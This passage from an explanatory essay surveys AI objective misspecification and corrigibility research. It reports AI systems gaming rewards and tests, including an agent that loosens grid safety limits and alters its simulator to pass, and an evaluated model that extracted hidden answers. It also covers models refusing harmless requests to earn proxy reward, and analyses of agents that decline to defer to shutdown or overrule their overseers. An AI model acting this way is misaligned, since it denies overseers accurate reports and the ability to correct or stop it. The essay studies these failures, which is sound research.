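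In the same example, the designers reward the agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid, so the agent loosens the safety limits, and it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could easily correct the objective once they noticed this, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many such failures to list in advance.

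### Do outcomes have to be judged one by one?

The theorem assumes that U is independent across outcomes, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under that assumption, a designer who says that a blackout on Monday would be bad has conveyed nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Human preferences are not independent in this way, so an instruction of a few dozen characters, such as "Don't let the hospitals lose power", rules out a huge number of outcomes.

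Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove an extension of the bound for outcomes divided into known cells. U is the same for every outcome in a cell but independent between cells, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all beyond it. The bound keeps the same form, except that p is now the probability of reaching some outcome in a cell, and the agent needs information about cells instead of single outcomes.

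This could lower the bound enormously. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4.

They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help this much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, where the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound doesn't change. That is plausible for two records of the grid that differ by one line in a log, but less so for a broad category such as "the hospitals keep their power", which an agent could usually achieve in many different ways, some of them available whatever the environment is like.

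Even in the extension, people can't use what they learn about one category to judge another, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem also assumes that U is independent of what the environment makes attainable, although people often adapt their wishes to what they can get. So the result shows that a capable agent needs a great deal of information if value has no simple pattern. The large numbers in the coding example therefore depend on how simple the pattern of human values is, which remains an open question.

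Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that maximises expected V, multiplied by a weight, minus a penalty for moving away from a default, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. When the weight is zero, the agent keeps to the default, and as the weight grows, it approaches a pure maximiser of expected V. If some of the policies in that random choice would in fact do better than others, then however few bits the designer can convey, there is an objective within that limit and a weight with which the agent does better than the default.

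The proof constructs an objective V that is mostly noise with a slight trace of U. A small initial increase in optimisation pressure shifts the agent towards policies that score above average on V. Since the noise is unrelated to U, these policies also score slightly higher on U on average, so weak enough pressure does more good than harm. But this proves only that some helpful objective exists. A designer whose V was negatively correlated with U would do harm from the first increase in pressure, and she can't use the theorem to work out which kind of objective she has or when to stop.

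### What experimenters have measured

Researchers can test these ideas by training a model on one reward and tracking its performance by a better standard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this with language models in 2022. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), the score on the training reward kept rising while performance by the better standard peaked and then fell. The better standard was a fixed "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgements, so the experiment compared two models and did not directly compare a model with people.

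More recent experiments have found similar curves. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary training pushed the proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. True reward improved at first but later collapsed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the proxy reward rose while its agreement with an independent "oracle" steadily worsened. The gains in proxy reward tended to come from answers that the oracle rejected. For example, some models learned to refuse harmless requests because refusing earned a high proxy reward.

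*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with known biases in the reward. With two of these biases, one favouring answers that praised themselves and the other favouring certain wording, the proxy reward kept climbing in both datasets while the unbiased reward fell or levelled off. No hacking appeared in two other settings. The paper suggests that the behaviour the bias favoured was rare there, so the model had little chance to discover it. If so, a longer search might have found it, as it does in the table of loopholes. The hacked models got worse at the tasks they trained on, but some scored only slightly lower on general tests.

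A model's earlier training also affects whether it exploits a flawed reward. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), most off-the-shelf models have little tendency to do so and can still benefit from training on such a reward, but examples of exploitation in earlier training data can give them the tendency. Models that learned to exploit the reward did so in fewer than 100 steps. By the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and Qwen3-8B were exploiting it in over 96 per cent of cases. Some models turned to exploitation when they had stopped improving at the real task, while others gave up correct solutions they had been producing.

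These experiments follow one model as training continues. Comparing different models gives a more encouraging result. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse coding agents do on hidden tests than on the tests they can see. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gap was smaller, though even the strongest had one. The gap probably shrinks because stronger models are better at working out what the tests were for, as well as at passing them. Greater capability is not the same as harder optimisation of a fixed score, and the theorems concern an agent that uses extra capability only to raise its score.

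An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a model's measured ability can depend on whether hacked results count as successes. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

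METR (2026) counted GPT-5.6 Sol as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does. It was 71 hours when METR left them out, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It was more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement, and thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

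With cheating included in the score, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is over twenty times as long as METR's usual method gives. METR judged from other evidence that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. But the evaluation doesn't show that more optimisation made the model worse at real work.

### Does training produce a maximiser?

The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Marklund and colleagues are about agents that maximise V. People usually build AI models by training them on a reward, and a model trained on V need not have V as its goal. It may have learned habits that earned high rewards during training. A model rewarded for passing tests might have learned to write careful code, and would then not look for loopholes.

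LaCroix notes that researchers distinguish "outer" alignment, whether the objective is well specified, from "inner" alignment, whether the system's behaviour matches the objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that trained systems don't fully satisfy their training objective, which is itself at best a proxy for what people want. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then freeze the model, so it isn't explicitly optimising anything when people use it. They mention the worry that it might still behave as if it were, and call for research on when frozen systems are safe.

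This caveat makes the theorems less directly applicable, but it isn't entirely reassuring. If training can fail to instil V, it can also fail when V states U perfectly, and the model may then pursue something nobody chose.

Some experiments also suggest that models learn more than fixed habits. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that larger models trained on flawed coding tests began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them before they regularly hacked the tests. When the experimenters blocked the known exploits, the models exploited the remaining gaps. Training on a correct reward stopped the open hacking, but it resumed quickly once the flawed reward was restored.

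A habit of using one particular exploit would not have adapted like this. But the experimenters were still rewarding these models as they adapted, so the results leave open what the models would do after training ends. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had finished training it, and the model still looked for hidden answers. It may have been pursuing a high score or repeating a method that had worked in training, and these explanations lead to different predictions about what it would do in a setting with no score.

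## Should the agent treat its objective as evidence of what was wanted?

Scoring an irrigation controller on yield gives it partial information about what the farming cooperative wants. The controller could maximise expected true value, U, and treat the yield objective, V, as part of its evidence about U. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states this proposal as three principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Writing down an objective is a kind of human behaviour, so V counts as evidence under the third principle.

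This would answer Jackson's demand that a guide to action be present to the agent's mind. The controller has no access to U, but it can assign probabilities to what U might be. Normative externalists can accept the proposal too. If U is what the members want, the controller's uncertainty about U is uncertainty about a fact, like Jill's uncertainty about the drugs, so nobody has to weigh moral theories by their probability.

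### Reading a reward in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) works out how a machine could infer what its designer wanted from the reward it was given. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, so it would drive straight through if it took the reward literally.

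Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. Write E[U | V] for the true value Alice would get, in those situations, from a robot maximising V. If her true objective is U, the probability that she writes V is:

P(V | U) = exp(β × E[U | V]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | V′])

The sum runs over every objective V′ she might have written, and β measures how good she is at writing objectives. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer U from V, multiplying P(V | U) by the prior probability of U.

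Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice could only have written a reward that penalises grass or one that ignores it. If she dislikes grass, the first is worth 10 to her and the second 7. If she doesn't mind grass, the first is worth only 8, because of the detours, and the second 10. With β equal to 1, she would penalise grass with a probability of 0.95 if she dislikes it and 0.12 if she doesn't. If her reward penalises grass, a robot that began with even odds should now put the chance that she dislikes it at 89 per cent.

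The same calculation leaves the robot's probabilities for how bad lava is unchanged. There was no lava in the situations Alice had in mind, so her reward would have worked equally well whether she hated lava or didn't care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's silence about lava would be informative only if she had thought about it.

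The irrigation controller could likewise reason that if the engineer believed it could use only the drip lines, he would have scored it on yield whether or not the members cared about drinking water. Suppose the controller therefore thinks it equally likely that the members want only yield and that they want what U measures.

| Plan | Expected value if they want only yield | Expected value if they want U | Average |
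|---|---|---|---|
| **A: reservoir** | 0 | −25 | −12.5 |
| **B: groundwater** | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| **C: dam** | 4 | −5 | −0.5 |
| **D: drip lines** | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The controller now chooses D, which is best for the members given the same evidence. A forecast of the season would help them again, because the controller would respond to it as an agent that maximised U would.

If the controller were more than five-sixths sure that the members wanted only yield, it would go back to pumping groundwater. It might well be that sure if the engineer had known about the pumps and scored the controller on yield anyway. The table assumes that a unit of yield is worth the same under both hypotheses, which raises the same problem as comparing moral theories.

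### Does expected value keep the robot out of the lava?

Being unsure about lava isn't enough to make a robot avoid it. Suppose crossing the lava saves time worth 2, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The average is 0, so crossing has an expected value of 2, and a robot maximising expected U crosses.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix that if a robot can't learn more, maximising expected reward over many possible rewards gives the same behaviour as maximising their average, so its uncertainty makes no difference. Their robot instead sampled possible rewards and planned for the worst of them. In simulated grid worlds, it entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward literally, including in some worlds where the designer had no way to refer to lava and the robot had only raw sensor readings.

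Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that Alice had trained only on familiar terrain. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake some of the lava for the target. The inferring robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and also work out how unsure to be about that reward. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot sets the value of its starting position to zero under every possible reward, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Worst-case planning would also keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

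The success in these experiments came from caution as well as inference, so it doesn't directly support maximising expected value. A subjective consequentialist can also get the same behaviour by using a better prior or by asking Alice. If the robot knows that strange terrain is more often disastrous than wonderful, and replaces −10 with −100, the average for lava falls to −30 and the robot goes round. With the original figures, a robot that could ask without penalty would go round if Alice said −10 and cross otherwise. It would expect (0 + 2 + 12) / 3, or about 4.7, compared with 2 from crossing without asking.

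### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a robot that a person may want to stop. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can disable its off switch and act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

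Suppose the act has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to her and a 0.3 chance of being worth −20, while switching off is worth 0. In the third row of the table, she knows which case she is in, and in the fourth, she makes the wrong decision with probability e.

| | Act is good (0.7) | Act is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| **Switch off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defer, no errors** | 10 | 0 | 7 |
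| **Defer, errors** | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 7 − 13e |

A robot maximising a person's expected value should defer to her if she is informed. If she makes mistakes with probability e, it should still defer as long as 7 − 13e is greater than 1, which holds when e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.5, halfway between switching off (0) and acting (1). The robot gains from deferring because her decision depends on what is good for her, so it would gain nothing from an off switch that was triggered at random, such as by lightning.

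Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure the act is worth 10 and the person's error rate is e, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), so it should act at once if she might err at all. A slightly less certain robot should tolerate only a little error. If it sees a 0.99 chance that the act is good, it should stop deferring once her error rate passes 2 per cent.

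Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, where nobody would want the child to be able to switch it off. Designers also can't simply make a robot as unsure as possible about people's preferences. A robot that ignores what it knows about them will often propose the wrong act, and the loss is greater when it has more acts to choose from.

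Deferring resembles Jill's choice of drug A, since both avoid a gamble that might end very badly. But Jill knows that A isn't the best drug, whichever of the others is the cure. Deferring to an informed person does as well as the best alternative whether acting would be good or bad, because the robot gets to act in the first case and stops in the second. So even an objective consequentialist can call deferring right.

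Deferring differs because it gives the robot information. It is more like testing John's blood to find out which drug will cure him, which would raise the expected value of Jill's choice from 90 to 100. Once the person can err, the two kinds of consequentialist disagree again. If she wrongly stops a good act, deferring has lost 10 in value, and an objective consequentialist must say that the robot should have gone ahead.

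### Would such an agent always defer?

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the game relies on strong assumptions about the agent. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that works with ranges of probabilities. Good's theorem doesn't cover such agents, and they sometimes refuse free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general. An agent that recognised this would assign some probability to updating wrongly, which could give it reason to refuse information.

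A robot that stops deferring won't necessarily act, though. Under the earlier risk-averse rule, which squares the probability of each improvement on the worst outcome, the robot in the game above stops deferring when the person's error rate passes about 24 per cent, much earlier than before. It then switches itself off, because acting scores −5.3, so it is less useful but no harder to stop. Neth's point still counts against the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference.

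Neth's second objection applies even to an ideal Bayesian agent. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel, and thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a perfectly clear answer has an expected value of 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability e, the expected value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41e. Rob should then book without asking if e exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and people mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves more often than that.

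This is consistent with valuing learning. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would be happy to hear Alice's answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem only covers hearing the answer and then choosing freely, whereas deferring requires Rob to obey it.

A defender can reply that Rob is right to ignore Alice if it has good evidence that she will like the hotel. By its own estimate, it also loses little by deferring, since 40.5 − 41 × 0.02 is about 39.7. Neth accepts that Rob may be acting rationally, but points out that this depends on its prior. The machine was made uncertain because people can't specify their preferences correctly, and there is no reason to think they will find it easier to specify the correct prior over them. Neth answers the suggestion that failures to defer would be rare by saying that one could be catastrophic and that misleading signals are common.

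Private information can also give an agent reason not to defer, even if the human never makes a mistake. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an AI system has code for deleting a user's files. The code is equally likely to suit the old or the new version of her operating system. Only the AI knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which one she has.

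| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she should agree only when she has the new system, which gives an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. They would do better still if the AI told her everything it knows, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the best policy less deferential, as can giving the human more information. Maximising expected U therefore doesn't guarantee that people can always stop the agent.

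An agent that learns from answers might also avoid asking, or ask in a way that gets the answer it wants. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that assigns equal probability to cakes and deaths being what it should value, and can make one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which is right, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it can predict that people will say "cake", it knows that after asking it would bake one cake and score 1, so it prefers not to ask.

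The agent's mistake is to treat the answer as something that will change what is valuable. If it treated the answer as evidence of what is already valuable, it would value cakes as soon as it predicted that the answer would be "cake". Armstrong therefore requires that no act, including asking, change the agent's expected probability that a given value is correct, even conditional on some other fact. Treating V as evidence thus works only if the agent can't alter U by influencing what people tell it.

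### When the prior is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, supposes that programmers made an error in the machinery for learning U. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as 54. If so, the robot takes the risky act whatever she tells it.

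The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average outcome by 2.5. The remaining cases can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human would do better without the robot. Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot is convinced that carrying on is best. It is uncertain about the wrong possibilities, so no instruction from the human can correct it.

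If the robot is hard-coded to shut down on command, the human can order the safe act and press the button whenever the robot disobeys. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The gain disappears if the robot finds a way to avoid the button. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working correctly. Making it indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny benefit. Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified module that can override everything else, and a robot with no incentive to remove it.

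This reintroduces misspecification at a higher level. Instead of writing the right objective, the engineer now has to write a prior that gives some weight to the right objective, along with a model of how people's words and actions depend on it. This is easier in one respect, because a prior can cover many possibilities without ranking them correctly. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless one of those possibilities is close to the truth.

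*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot can follow every order, or use the orders to estimate what she wants and act on the estimate. If the robot's model is right and the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that infers her preferences optimally does better than one that always obeys. The worse her orders are, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, though the robot takes longer to learn what she wants.

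A robot that infers what people want can lose its advantage over one that simply obeys if its model leaves out something they care about. Suppose the controller can represent yield and drinking water but not salt in the neighbours' wells. When the members tell it to stop pumping groundwater, no preference it can represent accounts for the order, so it treats the order as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been and could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still gained from using their own judgement.

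That suggests giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few. Carey doubts that this can solve the problem, because nobody can compute with every possible value function and designers will have to take shortcuts. Milli and colleagues also propose having the robot obey at first while it tests whether each order, taken alone, fits its model. If orders often don't fit, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. With ten trial orders, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the later results of the others.

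Carey also gives a counterexample to the check. In it, a robot can't distinguish a good act from a bad one, so it records both under the same name. The robot seems to predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it does the bad act every time. The check doesn't detect the missing distinction because it can only find orders that the model fails to explain.

### Tests of agents that are unsure of their goal

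Until recently, researchers had tried such agents only on toy problems with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the video game *Minecraft* that helps a person build a house without being told what it should look like, which leaves more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant predicts what the person will do and what she wants, and uses the predictions to plan. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

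A standard learning algorithm failed at this. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The new assistant did much better with a simulated builder, who completed about 80 per cent of the house in 158 actions with its help, compared with about 71 per cent in 200 actions alone. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

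These results show that planning under uncertainty about a person's goal is feasible in a fairly complicated setting. They don't address Carey's objection, because Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its expectations were roughly right. A misplaced block is also easy to remove, whereas salt is hard to get out of a well.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even when a person makes no mistakes, her act can leave an observer unsure of her goal if the act is also optimal for another goal. Suppose an act is the only best one for one goal and one of two best acts for a second. An observer who thinks the two goals equally likely, and assumes that she picks at random between equally good acts, should be only two-thirds sure of the first goal after seeing the act.

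With language models, the user's prompt often serves as V. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of what the user intends, because it leaves out constraints she assumed and alternatives she already rejected. An agent that treated the prompt as evidence of what she wanted would sometimes ask her what she meant. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training from human ratings discourages such questions, since it rewards single responses that raters like.

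Researchers have begun to measure when agents ask for clarification. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for requesting them, then measures how much each question improves the result and how agents behave when they believe asking has a downside. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares models, and the software that runs them, on 48 adapted tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. This is close to the rule for when the die player should buy a peek. Asking for a missing detail is a milder test than accepting shutdown, because an agent that asks still expects to finish the task, while one that accepts shutdown may have to abandon it.

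### Following instructions as given

Someone could reject the approach and say that a machine should do what people tell it. The case for obedience is strongest for orders like "run the drip lines for an hour" or "don't touch the reservoir", which leave much less room for a harmful interpretation than "maximise yield" does. The controller was obeying "maximise yield" when it pumped salt into the wells, but that instruction is unusual because it leaves the machine to find the means.

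One reason for obedience is predictability. If the members tell an obedient controller to leave the reservoir alone, they know what it will do. To predict an inferring controller, they would also have to know its estimate of their preferences and how it interprets their order. Its response to the same order could change as it gathers evidence. If it opens the reservoir, they may not be able to tell whether it has estimated their preferences more accurately than they did or has a sign error.

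In other cases, inference is more predictable than literal obedience. A literal controller told to water the fields "every day" would water them during a flood, which none of the members would expect. People rely on listeners to fill in what they leave unsaid, so a machine that takes every word literally can be as surprising as one that guesses. The members could reduce both kinds of surprise by having the controller infer what vague orders mean and comply with clear ones.

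The other reason is authority. Suppose the members vote to keep the dam shut, and the controller is 95 per cent sure they would be happier with it open. As evidence of what they want, their vote may be outweighed by the controller's other evidence. But the vote is also a decision, which the members may be entitled to make even if they are wrong. An employee who thinks a manager has chosen badly can object, and may refuse to do something seriously wrong, but doesn't usually get to carry out a different plan. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares a machine that resists correction to an employee who ignores criticism and is clever enough to stop the company from firing him.

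A defender of inference can include this in U by supposing that the members value deciding for themselves. Overruling them would then lower U, but the controller would still do it when it expected a large enough benefit. Someone who believes in the members' authority will think that the controller has no right to weigh that benefit. This disagreement would remain even if the controller's prior were perfect, because it concerns who should decide as well as what will turn out best.

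The members' authority is also limited, since they have no right to order salt put into their neighbours' wells, yet an obedient controller would do it. When an order concerns only their own affairs, especially an order to stop, obedience usually does little harm compared with what a mistaken controller could do. Milli and colleagues reach a similar position by considering only the value of outcomes. They think robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now their designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

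## Should an agent with a flawed objective maximise at all?

A robot that obeys an order it disagrees with gives up some value by its own estimate. Researchers have also proposed agents that would hold back without being told to, by choosing at random among ordinary acts, refusing certain acts outright or lacking some preferences. An old argument against these proposals is that a competent agent must maximise the expected value of something, because people could cheat any other agent through a series of trades.

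### The argument from exploitation

Suppose a machine prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. A trader can charge it a penny to swap its apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple it started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out an argument from money pumps to a prediction about advanced AI, and rejects it. (He is not the Bales who distinguished criteria of rightness from decision procedures.) The argument runs as follows:

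1. An agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness says that it can compare any two prospects. Transitivity says that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity says that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when that chance is low enough. Independence says that if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting something else instead.
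2. If an agent violates any of these axioms, someone can lead it through a series of trades to a certain loss.
3. Developers will put a great deal of work into making advanced agents competent, so those agents won't be open to such trades.
4. So advanced agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, so step 2 lacks support. The closest case is an agent that prefers B to any gamble on A that carries a risk of C, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of C. The agent gets something it wants for the penny, so it hasn't accepted a certain loss, though it may have made a poor bargain.

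Adam Bales also doubts step 3. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give them cyclic preferences like those of the machine with the fruit. This happens if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Yet boards keep voting this way despite ruthless commercial competition. An agent with such preferences loses money through trades only if someone offers them, and a fraudster who wants its money can simply lie to it. Making an agent fully immune to such trades would also take effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in much detail.

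He accepts the weaker conclusion that competition will push agents to behave like maximisers in the situations where people are most likely to exploit them. An agent can have consistent preferences within a limited scope and none outside it. A chess program that searches only legal moves picks the strongest one it can find and never evaluates hacking its opponent's computer. An irrigation controller could likewise rank schedules for the drip lines consistently without having any preferences about the village reservoir.

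Even the original conclusion would rule out very little, because every possible course of behaviour maximises some utility function. The machine with the fruit maximises one if it values a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. More generally, we can assign positive utility to whatever acts an agent performs and zero to all others. To predict how advanced agents will behave, we therefore need a further claim about which utility functions they will have.

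A more basic difficulty is that the exploitation argument gives an agent a reason to maximise something, but not a reason to maximise V when V differs from U. A money pump makes an agent worse off by its own preferences. The irrigation controller that maximises crop yield may be immune to every money pump, but it still pumps groundwater and lets salt into the neighbours' wells. The farming cooperative would do better with a controller that chose the drip lines, even if it occasionally lost a few pence to a money pump.

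### Choosing at random from ordinary acts

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as an alternative to maximising in a 2016 workshop paper. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the method in its announcement, *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of acts, which might give each act the probability that a person would choose it. The agent ranks the acts by expected V, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from those at random.

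With q = 0.1, the agent discards the bottom 90 per cent of the distribution, so the probability of each remaining act can rise at most tenfold. If a human manager would drain the reservoir once in 10,000 seasons, a quantiliser that imitates such managers will drain it at most once in 1,000, however highly V scores the plan. Write γ(a) for the probability of act a in the trusted distribution, P(a) for the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, and c(a) for the harm it does, which is never negative. Then:

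Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent sampled its acts from the trusted distribution. This bound holds however harms are assigned to acts, so it doesn't depend on knowing what V leaves out. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected V. A rule that gave some act more than 1/q times its trusted probability would break the guarantee if that act were the only harmful one.

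The earlier model of loopholes, in which one option in 1,000 has a V of 100 but a U of −20, shows what the agent gains and risks. If all options are equally likely in the trusted distribution, different values of q give these averages:

| q | Chance of choosing a loophole | Expected V | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (copy the distribution)** | 0.1% | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| **0.1** | 1% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
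| **0.01** | 10% | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.001** | 100% | 100 | −20 |

The expected loss from loopholes is 0.02 in the first row and 0.2 in the second. At q = 0.1, the better choice of ordinary options more than makes up for the extra loss. At q = 0.001, only loopholes are left. In practice, an engineer who didn't know how common or how bad loopholes were couldn't tell which q to use.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related guarantee for agents that observe a false reward in some states. Suppose an agent divides its time evenly among 100 states that all show a reward of at least 0.9, and the true reward is 0 in five of them. Its average true reward is still at least 95/100 × 0.9 = 0.855. An agent that sought only the highest observed reward might settle in one of the five and get nothing. The guarantee is weaker if the agent has to spend much of its time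 travelling between states with high rewards.

Quantilisers will rarely find brilliant plans that no person would think of, so their caution reduces the benefits of a capable machine as well as the risks. Their bound on expected harm also helps little if ordinary acts already carry a high expected harm. If people's usual way of running a power grid has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 might raise that to one in 100.

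A further problem is that increases in risk can multiply over repeated choices. Suppose a flood happens only if the controller opens one valve on Monday and another on Tuesday. If a person would open each with an independent probability of one in 100, the probability of a flood is one in 10,000. A controller that quantilises separately each day can raise each probability to one in ten, which makes the flood 100 times as likely. If the flood required ten such acts, the factor would be ten billion. Quantilising over plans for the whole period restores the limit of ten, but leaves the controller much less room to improve on what people would do.

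A quantiliser could also score very well on V by handing its work to a maximiser. MIRI points out that the bound covers this act too, since a quantiliser will rarely delegate in this way if the trusted distribution gives the act a very low probability. This protection depends on having a suitable distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an entry on a discussion forum about rationality and AI, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

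### Acts ruled out in advance

If people can name the acts they fear most, they can forbid them directly. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training machines with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever value they might produce. Suppose a machine calculates that killing millions of innocent people would maximise value. Either people really do want this, or the machine is misaligned. We should think misalignment far more likely, both before and after learning the result of the calculation.

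For example, suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that Aidan is misaligned in a way that makes it favour mass killing, and one in a million that a well-aligned machine would rightly favour it. If Aidan does favour it, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is misaligned. So when a rule against mass killing changes what Aidan does, it will almost always prevent a disaster.

A constraint can help the controller in a similar way. If the engineer forbids draining the reservoir, the controller will pump groundwater even after a forecast of a dry season. The cooperative then loses 10 instead of 50. It still loses the 10 because nobody forbade pumping salt into the wells. Barrington recognises that a machine will look for loopholes in its duties. For example, a machine forbidden to kill people might make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

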